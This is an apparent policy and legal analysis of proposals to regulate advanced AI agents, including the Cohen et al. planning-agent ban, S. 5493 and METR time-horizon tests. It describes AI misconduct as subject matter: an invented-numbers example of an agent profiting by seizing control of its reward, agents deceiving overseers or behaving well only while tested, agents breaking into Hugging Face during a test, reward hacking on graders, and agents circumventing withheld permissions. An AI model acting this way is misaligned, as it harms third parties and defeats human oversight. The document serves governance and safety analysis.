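*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that governments should forbid developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to better advance a given goal over a long period.

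This is a technology-based definition because it depends on what the developer designed the algorithm to do. It covers two of the four properties that Chan and colleagues describe, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It does not require the agent to act directly on the world, so it includes a planner whose plans a person reads and carries out. Cohen and colleagues include such a planner because they think it has an incentive to deceive the people who oversee it, and a person who reads a deceptive plan may not be much of a safeguard.

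The argument is easiest to follow for reinforcement learning, where a developer tells an agent to maximise a reward that people control. People may at some point withhold the reward. An agent that plans far enough ahead will expect this, and could prevent it by taking control of the reward away from them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the planning period affects whether an agent does better by obeying or by trying to seize control. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day of satisfactory work, and there is a 1% chance each day that its operators will stop the points for good. If it obeys, its expected total over T days is 99 × (1 − 0.99^T) points. It could instead spend the first five days trying to seize control, then get a point on every remaining day if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If its chance of success is q, its expected total is q × (T − 5) points.

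| Days the agent plans ahead | Obeying | Seizing control, 50% chance of success | Seizing control, 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 165 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 498 | 50 |

An agent that plans ten days ahead does better by obeying, while one that plans a thousand days ahead does far better by seizing control, but only if it has a good chance of succeeding. This is why the ban needs both "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". A legislator could not simply write a safe number of days into a statute, because the break-even point of 165 days depends on the agent's chance of success, which nobody would know.

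The argument assumes that the agent calculates its expected reward and acts on the result. Reinforcement learning may instead produce a system with habits that happened to earn reward in training. Such a system might never consider seizing control, however long its tasks were. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a large model's internals which kind of system it is.

### Why Cohen and colleagues distrust safety tests

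Cohen and colleagues think that testing, the usual way to deal with this uncertainty, is "unlikely to uncover these dangerous tendencies" in a sufficiently capable planning agent. They reason that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the agent would act with a real opportunity to escape human control, unless the test includes such an opportunity. But if it does, a failed test could be the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent. A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

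The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this dilemma only partly. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, so the test revealed a dangerous tendency. It also harmed another company, which is the risk of testing an agent that can escape. The agents did little to look harmless during the test, perhaps because they weren't capable enough or had no long-term aim to protect. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the agents that Cohen and colleagues have in mind, which would plan much better than people. But it suggests that companies' current agents are still worth testing.

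### Resources as a sign of danger

If tests can't show which planning agents are dangerous, regulators need another way to identify them. Cohen and colleagues propose judging an agent by the resources used to build it, such as computing power and data. Regulators would decide which abilities are dangerous and estimate what resources could be enough to produce them. Any long-term planning agent built with at least that much would count as dangerous, even if it had done nothing alarming in tests. Cohen and colleagues also want "stringent controls" on the resources themselves.

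This limit resembles the compute thresholds in the EU and California, but those apply to general-purpose models of every kind. The proposed ban would apply only to planning agents, so regulators could set the limit quite low without making an ordinary chatbot illegal. But they would have to decide which systems are planning agents.

The resources also have to include finished models. Developers in 2026 rarely start from nothing. They can download a large language model that someone else trained at great expense, then train it for long tasks with a little extra computing power. Almost no agent would reach the limit if regulators counted only this extra training. Counting the original model too would extend the "stringent controls" on resources to models that people can already download, and no government can take back every copy.

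### Whether the language-model agents of 2026 qualify

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and the definition applies differently after each. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The training corrects each prediction separately and never favours a word for its effects a thousand words later. The model can write a plan for robbing a bank because its training text included such plans, but its developer didn't design it to choose the plan that works best. After this stage, the model therefore doesn't meet the definition of a long-term planning agent.

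The second stage is reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program. The model reads files, changes them and runs the program, perhaps hundreds of times, and receives a reward if the program works at the end. Training then makes the whole successful series of actions more likely. It reinforces early steps because of a much later result, which is close to preferring plans for their effect on a goal.

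The maker of a coding agent could still give a court three reasons why the definition doesn't apply. First, unlike a chess engine, a language model has no separate part that compares possible plans and picks the best, although it sometimes compares plans in its written reasoning. Second, the company might say that it designed the agent to be helpful and that any planning is a side effect. Third, a six-hour task is hardly "long-term" compared with the months or years in the argument about reward.

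The last reason is the strongest legally, but it reveals a weakness in the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did serious damage without needing to plan a year ahead, so the definition would not cover them if a court took "long-term" to mean months. If the court took it to mean hours, most agents trained with reinforcement learning on long coding tasks would probably meet the design part of the definition, and the ban would depend on whether they were capable enough.

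Evasion would also be fairly easy. A developer could train a model only on tasks that take a few minutes and use the scaffold to combine them into a week's work. It could also use distillation, training a second model on recordings of a reinforcement-trained agent's work. The second model would have learned entirely by imitation, like a model in the first stage, but it might plan almost as well as the agent it copied. Regulators could treat the recordings as a controlled resource, but they would need to know where the recordings came from.

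### What became of the proposal

None of the laws described so far uses this definition or bans planning agents. The paper by Cohen and colleagues has 32 citations in the research database Scopus, which is few for a proposal to ban the kind of machine that the largest AI companies were about to build. Since 2024 those companies have trained and sold agents for longer and longer tasks.

Osogami (2025), in *Position*, shares the concern about existential risk but argues that regulators should instead measure an agent's autonomy by the series of actions it takes by itself. Like Ansari, he objects that training compute misses ability gained at run time. An inspector could read a series of actions from a log, whereas a neural network's plans are hard to see. But an operator could make every series look short by having an employee click "approve" after each action. Those approvals wouldn't change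 whether an agent meets Cohen and colleagues' definition, which depends on how the developer designed it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's ban and its pause. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Schlangen, 2026), published in Reason, describes a further prohibition on systems that might lead to superintelligence. The ban, the pause and the further prohibition create three legal categories.

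| Category | What puts a system in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | It displays at least one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
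| Advanced AI system | Its developer trained it with 10^25 or more operations | Development stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules; after that, companies need a charter |

The first two categories are defined by capability and the third by technology. The compute threshold is nearly the same as the EU's, but a European company above it has to assess risks and file documents, while an American one would have to stop.

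Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compared this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in a summary they released on September 3, before the full text. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to the summary, the penalties would apply to anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, so evading them would also be an offence.

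#### Better than humans at most things

The September 3 summary defined superintelligence more broadly, to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". General-purpose chatbots arguably did that already. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote the same day that he could see arguments for a temporary pause, but that the proposal "clearly goes too far" (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. This definition is narrower, but it still has two gaps.

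One gap is which humans to compare the system with. A model may write better legal briefs than most adults and worse ones than most experienced lawyers. The other is how to count domains. If each school subject is a domain, a model with no body could outperform people in nearly all of them. If each occupation is a domain, nursing, plumbing and childcare count as much as mathematics, and the same model does much worse. The word "cognitive" helps a little, but manual jobs also involve thinking, such as when a plumber works out where a leak comes from.

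Companies' own statements may supply some of the evidence. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in terms close to the bill's, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On September 3, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. Under S. 5493, a remark like that could be used as evidence in a criminal trial. Companies would soon stop making such remarks, much as Tesla changed how it described its cars once the description had legal consequences.

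#### Able to disempower humanity

The other branch of the definition is based on planning and the ability to carry out a plan rather than on a comparison with people, so it comes closer to the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. A system that was mediocre at most tasks but extremely good at hacking and strategy could meet it.

Nobody can test this ability directly. A government would have to infer it from a model's smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers, copying itself and obtaining money, and judge whether together they were sufficient. The government would also have to decide what resources to assume the model has. The same model may be harmless on one laptop and dangerous as a thousand copies with access to a bank account, and the bill's definition applies to a "system" without specifying which of these setups counts as the system.

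### The precursor characteristics

The precursor list is meant to apply before anyone builds superintelligence, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would apply only afterward. According to Schlangen, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. Another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Stan reports that the bill's official section-by-section summary also names a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

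Under S. 5493, a single trait is enough to make a system illegal. The prohibition also applies to internal use, which the laws discussed earlier handle badly. The dispute over whether EU law covered OpenAI's unreleased research model would not arise under the bill, because OpenAI had developed and used the model.

The word "possess" makes the prohibition much broader, because it covers anyone who downloads a model that can hack, including a student or a hospital's security team. It also covers a laboratory that discovers one of the traits while testing its own model. The laboratory ought to report the discovery to the regulator, but the threat of prison for possession gives it a reason not to test for the traits.

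A capability-based definition also fits hacking poorly. The sponsors' summary refers to removing capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", but authorisation depends on who owns the target, and a model needs the same skills either way. Security firms pay for models that break into systems because their customers want to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. A law based on the skill would have to ban those models or exempt their users, and exempting users would make the rule partly function-based.

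#### Models already in use

Schlangen objects that the list would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories run today. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when they announced it that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions closely match traits on the list.

The sponsors could reply that this is the purpose of the bill. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Casar, in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and called for an immediate ban on such systems. If that description is right, a definition that excluded every current model would be a mistake. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to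 ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher in OpenAI's safety department and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill.

There is also a practical case for acting on precursors to superintelligence. A model that can do AI research could help build a stronger one, which could help build the next, so a regulator who waits for proof of superintelligence may have very little time to respond. Schlangen reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

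But the sponsors' reply conflicts with other parts of the bill, which temporarily pauses advanced systems and then charters the companies that build them. If every advanced model displays a precursor trait, those models are already illegal, so the pause adds nothing and the companies the department charters would have almost no products to sell. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a statute so broadly that another part becomes pointless. A judge might therefore interpret the traits narrowly and conclude that today's models don't display them, contrary to what the sponsors announced.

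Schlangen's wider complaint, that the bill punishes what a system could do rather than harm it has done, is less persuasive. The federal machinegun law likewise makes it a crime to possess a machinegun, even if the owner never fires it. But an inspector can take a rifle apart to see how its trigger works, and can't check what an AI system could do in the same way.

### "Could lead to" and "automate" in a criminal law

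American courts apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal statutes. They also strike down criminal laws so loose that prosecutors can decide for themselves whom to charge.

A useful comparison is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal sentencing provision was too vague. The provision lengthened the sentences of people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, such as burglary, and estimate how dangerous it was. The court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did.

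"Could lead to" looks more like the wording the court rejected. To decide whether a trait could lead to superintelligence, which nobody has built, a jury would have to imagine the inventions in between, and researchers disagree about what those would be. The word "could" also sets no minimum probability. Better memory, skill at mathematics and the ability to write working computer code could all lead to superintelligence, and millions of people use AI to write code every day.

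How much this matters depends on whether the list of six traits is complete or only gives examples. If it is complete, a prosecutor has to prove one of the six, and "could lead to" only explains why Congress chose them. If the traits are examples, a prosecutor could charge a defendant over a seventh trait the defendant had never heard of. Such an open category would probably not survive a legal challenge. The drafters could avoid this problem by defining precursors as the six traits "and no others", and letting Congress add to the list.

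"Automate" has a clear meaning, but it's less clear how much a system has to automate. Engineers have long used programs that try a hundred training settings overnight and keep the best one. Such a program automates a step in AI research, but nobody would call it a precursor to superintelligence. At the other extreme, a system might choose research questions, run the experiments and build its own successor without help. The words "the process of" suggest that Congress means the whole process, in which case few if any current models qualify. A looser reading would include an agent that does a third of a researcher's work, and perhaps the overnight program too.

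Schlangen points out that the adverb "greatly" applies only to "accelerate", so a system that automates research is covered even if it speeds things up very little. It is also unclear whether doubling the rate of progress would count as "greatly" accelerating it. The statute would need a baseline, since the same progress can be fast compared with research done without AI and slow compared with last year's. METR's estimate also concerns the progress of a whole company, which uses many models and tools at once, whereas the bill applies the trait to a single system.

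The mental element of the offence could save some of this wording, because courts sometimes accept a vague term more readily when the prosecution must prove what the defendant knew. The penalties cover intentional and reckless violations, and a person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. This requirement would protect the student who downloads a model without knowing that it can hack. It would protect laboratories much less, because they measure how far their models speed up research and often publish the results. They would also have read the sponsors' statement that current models can automate research. A laboratory's lawyers might advise it to stop measuring, which would leave the public knowing less about the most dangerous systems.

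Under the rule of lenity, courts also resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Combined with the close reading in *Garland v. Cargill*, this rule makes courts more likely to interpret "automate" narrowly than to strike it down. The trait would then apply only to systems that can do nearly all of AI research, which a regulator would have wanted to stop earlier.

In September, Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" of passing, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not act. But its wording may reappear. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to Schlangen, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears there only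 once, without a definition, so the shorter bill would probably have to rely on the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" or find better wording.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A year before S. 5493, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department information about their models for testing and approval (Reason, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

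According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill describes superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that circumvent human control. A system must meet all three conditions. S. 5493 requires only superior performance and lists the ability to self-modify separately as a warning sign.

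The requirement of long autonomous operation makes this a better description of an AI agent. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one does not meet it, however clever it is. But adding requirements also gives a company more ways to avoid the definition. It could keep a superhuman system outside it by stopping the system every few hours and having an employee restart it. The word "potentially" is as broad as "could", since almost any system that can write code might rewrite part of itself.

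Vague wording is less harmful here because the description helps determine what the Energy Department's programme has to assess. Officials who include the wrong system waste some time on it, whereas the same error under S. 5493 could send an engineer to prison.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is weaker on internal use. The text reproduced by Congress.wiki defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A laboratory that ran an agent only on its own servers would not have deployed it, even if the agent broke into another company's computer systems.

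### The six systems under a design test and an ability test

The table shows how Cohen and colleagues' proposal and S. 5493 apply to the six test systems. The chatbot and both coding agents again run on a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, partly by reinforcement learning on long tasks. The chess engine was also trained by reinforcement learning, but with far fewer operations.

| System | Cohen and colleagues' ban | S. 5493 | Should be covered |
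|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No, because it took too few resources to build | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Probably, if regulators set the resource limit low enough | Yes | Yes |
| The same coding agent in disguise | Same as without the disguise | Yes | Yes |

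Both proposals exclude the simple software that the 1999 definition of an electronic agent covered. The chess engine comes closest to being restricted under the design test. It compares plans and prefers those that lead to victory, so it may count as a planning agent, and only the resource limit keeps it legal. S. 5493 excludes it because it beats people at one game, not in most domains.

S. 5493 covers the chatbot at least through the pause, because the model exceeds the compute line. The precursor list may cover it too, since a chatbot that writes research code for people may greatly accelerate their work. Cohen and colleagues' proposal might also cover the chatbot, because it uses the same trained model as the coding agent, and removing the tools doesn't change how the developer trained that model. A developer could avoid this by training a separate chat model without using long tasks.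 That would be expensive, but it would also make the chatbot safer, so in this case the design test would encourage a useful change.

The two proposals differ most when someone builds a dangerous agent in an unexpected way. Suppose a company uses 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train a small model to imitate the recorded work of a powerful coding agent. The company never designed the model to prefer one plan to another, so it may escape the design test unless regulators count the recordings as a resource. The model is also below the compute threshold for the pause. But if it can automate AI research, it displays a precursor trait, and S. 5493 prohibits it however the company built it.

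The design test works better than the ability test before anyone knows what a system can do. If a laboratory planned to train an agent on month-long tasks for a year, regulators could read the training plan and refuse permission before the work began. They couldn't apply an ability test until a version of the agent existed, and even then the result would depend on the agent showing what it can do. S. 5493 fills this gap with its pause, which is based on compute, so in practice the bill also relies partly on how developers build a system.

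Inspectors would need different evidence for each test. The design test requires a company's training records, which show what the company rewarded and over how many steps. The company holds those records and could describe them selectively, as car makers can when they explain what a car was designed to do. To test ability, an outsider with access to the finished model can try to make it hack a practice server. If the outsider succeeds, the company can hardly deny that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

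The proposals also place responsibility on different people. Cohen and colleagues target developers and whoever controls the resources. S. 5493 applies to anyone who possesses or deploys a prohibited system. It therefore also covers a business that built nothing but buys a finished planning agent, gives it passwords and leaves it running for a week, as well as the employee who clicks "approve" if that employee knows what the agent can do. The bill treats this business the same as one that keeps the same agent on an isolated computer and reads every step.

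## Whether tests can measure goal pursuit and task length

Courts could disagree about what words like "long-term" and "goal-directed" mean, so it would help if legislators could replace them with measurements, just as a law could define machineguns by their rate of fire. Researchers can now roughly measure how long a task an AI agent can finish, but they have made much less progress on measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal.

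### How METR measures task length

The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
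2. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It puts the model in a scaffold and has it attempt each task about six times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes.

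The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A statute that covered systems "able to operate for eight hours" would therefore test running time rather than difficulty, and would include the invoice script.

Splitting a long job into short runs also doesn't shorten the measured horizon if the tester lets each run pass notes to the next, because the task takes a person just as long however the agent divides it. Grouping many small jobs together doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

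### One model on both sides of an eight-hour line

Suppose a law applied to every model with a time horizon above eight hours. METR's curve has this form:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the horizon at 50% success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has H = 10 hours and b = 0.86, it succeeds half the time on a ten-hour task, because t/H is 1. For 80% success, (t/10)^0.86 must equal 1/4, so t = 10 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about two hours.

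| Success rate the law requires | The model's horizon | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47 minutes | No |
| 80% | 2 hours | No |
| 50% | 10 hours | Yes |
| 20% | 50 hours | Yes |

The model is the same in every row, so a law that named eight hours without a success rate would leave its status undecided.

The top of the table matters to a customer who wants dependable work, but a legislator worried about break-ins should probably look at the bottom, because an intruder who fails four times in five can try again. If the attempts were independent, ten attempts at a 50-hour task would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

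In practice, however, repeated attempts at a task are not independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. Low success rates are also hard to measure, because the tester needs tasks much longer than those the model can do reliably. The set METR was using in March 2026 had no tasks over 30 hours.

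### How firm the numbers are

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the task set contains few very long tasks.

METR (2026) examined how far its own choices of method moved the estimate.

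| Method | Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Standard, if the model had never failed a task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All five figures are inside the confidence interval, and three are below an eight-hour threshold. Leaving out the public tasks matters so much because Opus 4.6 did very well on five of them, which involve optimising AI software. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on those tasks.

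The strangest result is in the second row, where a model that never failed an easy task would have a horizon three hours shorter than the real model's, despite being strictly better. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Under an eight-hour law, a company could therefore lower its model's official score by making the model more reliable on easy tasks.

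METR also found a mistake in its calculations, and correcting it in March cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If a law had been based on those estimates, the correction would have changed companies' duties.

The human times are another weak point. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. By METR's own analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could really take two hours, or 32. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the rate at which horizons double. Forecasters can therefore still rely on the trend, but an error of that size could lead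 a court to place an agent on the wrong side of a fixed legal threshold.

A longer horizon doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A legal threshold of ten minutes would therefore separate models that hardly differ, a problem that a threshold of eight hours avoids.

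*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of maths puzzles and concludes that time horizons summarise performance on one benchmark and depend on which people's times and which tasks the tester uses. A statute would therefore have to specify the tasks as well as the number of hours. Developers could train on the tasks if the government published them. But if it kept them secret, as METR does with about 85% of its set, a company could not work out for itself whether the law applied, and the definition would fail Schuett's requirement of practicability.

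### The results of November 2026

By mid-2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the leading models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable (METR, 2026). In June, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

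*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed on November 20 with a new set of tasks, and its full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

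A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, so an eight-hour threshold would have covered no public model. By November the leading models would have exceeded it several times over. If a legislature spent a year debating the threshold, it would apply to a different generation of models from the one that existed when the debate began.

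The new set also includes tasks that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons estimated from real workplaces are much shorter than those from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80% success. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or almost nine hours for OpenAI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and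 none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

METR's numbers may not exaggerate some dangers, such as hacking. An agent often fails at an office task because it misjudged what a colleague wanted, but breaking into a computer system has a clear measure of success, much like the tasks that METR marks automatically. A regulator worried about hacking therefore has more reason to rely on those tasks than an employer does.

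### Two mathematical accounts of goal-directedness

A long time horizon shows that a model can finish long tasks, but not whether it would look for another way if someone blocked its first approach. A statute would need a measure of goal-directedness to cover that.

#### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese usually on the right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

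A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. They say the same of reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished program generally does not.

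A legislator who used this test would have to exclude the design process explicitly, or the definition would cover nearly everything that engineers make. But then a finished program whose behavior is fixed could fall outside the definition and still do harm.

The test's result for a chess engine depends on how the engine works. Suppose the rules change so that a player who gives checkmate loses. An engine that looks ahead using a list of the rules will play differently once someone updates the list. An engine that never looks ahead and has only learned which moves tend to win will keep giving checkmate until someone retrains it. So the test can count a harmless engine as an agent.

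A coding agent would probably pass this test, although its model's parameters are as fixed as those of any finished program. If a command that used to save files now deletes them, and the manual mentions this, a competent agent will read the manual and stop using the command. An inspector could run this experiment without looking inside the model.

#### Predicting actions from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows. Choose a goal. Work out how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, and assume as little else as possible about the system (this is the "maximum entropy"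 part). Find the level that best predicts the system's actual choices, then compare that prediction with a random guess:

score = average of [log(p) − log(1/n)], added up over all decisions

In this formula, p is the probability that the best goal-based prediction assigned to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions the system could have chosen. A score of zero means that the goal-based prediction is no better than guessing.

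MacDermott and colleagues also give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average of log(p) is −0.50 for this mouse and −0.69 for a random guess between two directions, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The thermostat scores very well on this measure. It has two settings, on and off, and the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts the setting every time, so it can score 0.69 per switching decision. With one decision every ten minutes, that is about 100 a day. A chess engine with 30 legal moves can score at most 3.4 per move, or 136 in a 40-move game, which is less than the thermostat can score in two days. Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't help, because the thermostat then gets a perfect score, and the engine can at most match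 it.

The two accounts therefore lead to opposite answers about the simplest machine on the list. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt, while MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal explains what it already does. Both are reasonable things to test, but neither test measures how dangerous a system is.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to guess the goal, and that a wrong guess can make a strongly goal-directed system look aimless. An aimless system can also easily look goal-directed, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. Their method also requires the tester to run alternative behaviours in the system's environment, so an investigator who had only the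 logs of an incident could not calculate a score.

When the measure was tried on a simulated grid of 40 squares, the score for the intended goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. Many different behaviours reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that a system was trying to. A company that wanted a low score could therefore ask for tests with easy goals.

#### Tests on language models

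Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. They gave models a task with simulated blocks and separately tested the skills it required, such as measuring the blocks and carrying out a plan. They used the results to calculate how well each model should do on the task if it fully used those skills, and compared that with how well it did. Most models fell short, and adding encouragement to the prompt made only a moderate difference.

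Unlike a time horizon, this separates effort from ability. But it measures how hard a model works at a goal the tester sets, so a model that does everything its user asks, and stops when it is denied access, could get a high score.

More open-ended tests are harder to interpret. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in 2026, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. In other difficult tasks, it occasionally misread subtle instructions. The log of such a run looks much the same whether the model pursued its goal weakly or misunderstood it.

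A cruder test would suit a statute better. The tester gives an agent a task, withholds a permission that the task needs, and records whether the agent stops, asks for help or gets around the restriction. OpenAI ran something like this by accident before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator could count the outcomes of a deliberate version without needing a theory of agency. The count would still depend on who ran the test and whether the agent recognised that it was being tested.

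### Scaffolds and the effort of the tester

A tester always measures a model together with a scaffold. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold from several, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It later checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These steps tend to raise the score.

A company testing its own model under a law with an eight-hour task-length threshold would have an incentive to get a low score. It could choose a poor scaffold, set a small budget and leave spurious failures uncorrected, without falsifying any results. Even a score from a fair test can become outdated if a customer later builds a better scaffold around the same model.

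The results also depend on how cheating is scored. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, and METR's reviewers look for such runs and correct the scores. Such a run should count as a failure when the aim is to learn whether a model can do useful work, but for a law about dangerous agents it is closer to a warning, because the model found a route that nobody intended. If the regulator copied the usual scoring, an agent that cheated on every long task would have a short horizon and might fall outside the law.

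Another problem is that a company may be able to edit the published results of tests on its own model. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) discloses that it wrote the first draft of the summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. The law doesn't require this much openness, and nothing suggests that the edits were misleading. But a regulator could hardly let a company edit the finding that determines whether it needs a licence.

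### Models that recognise a test

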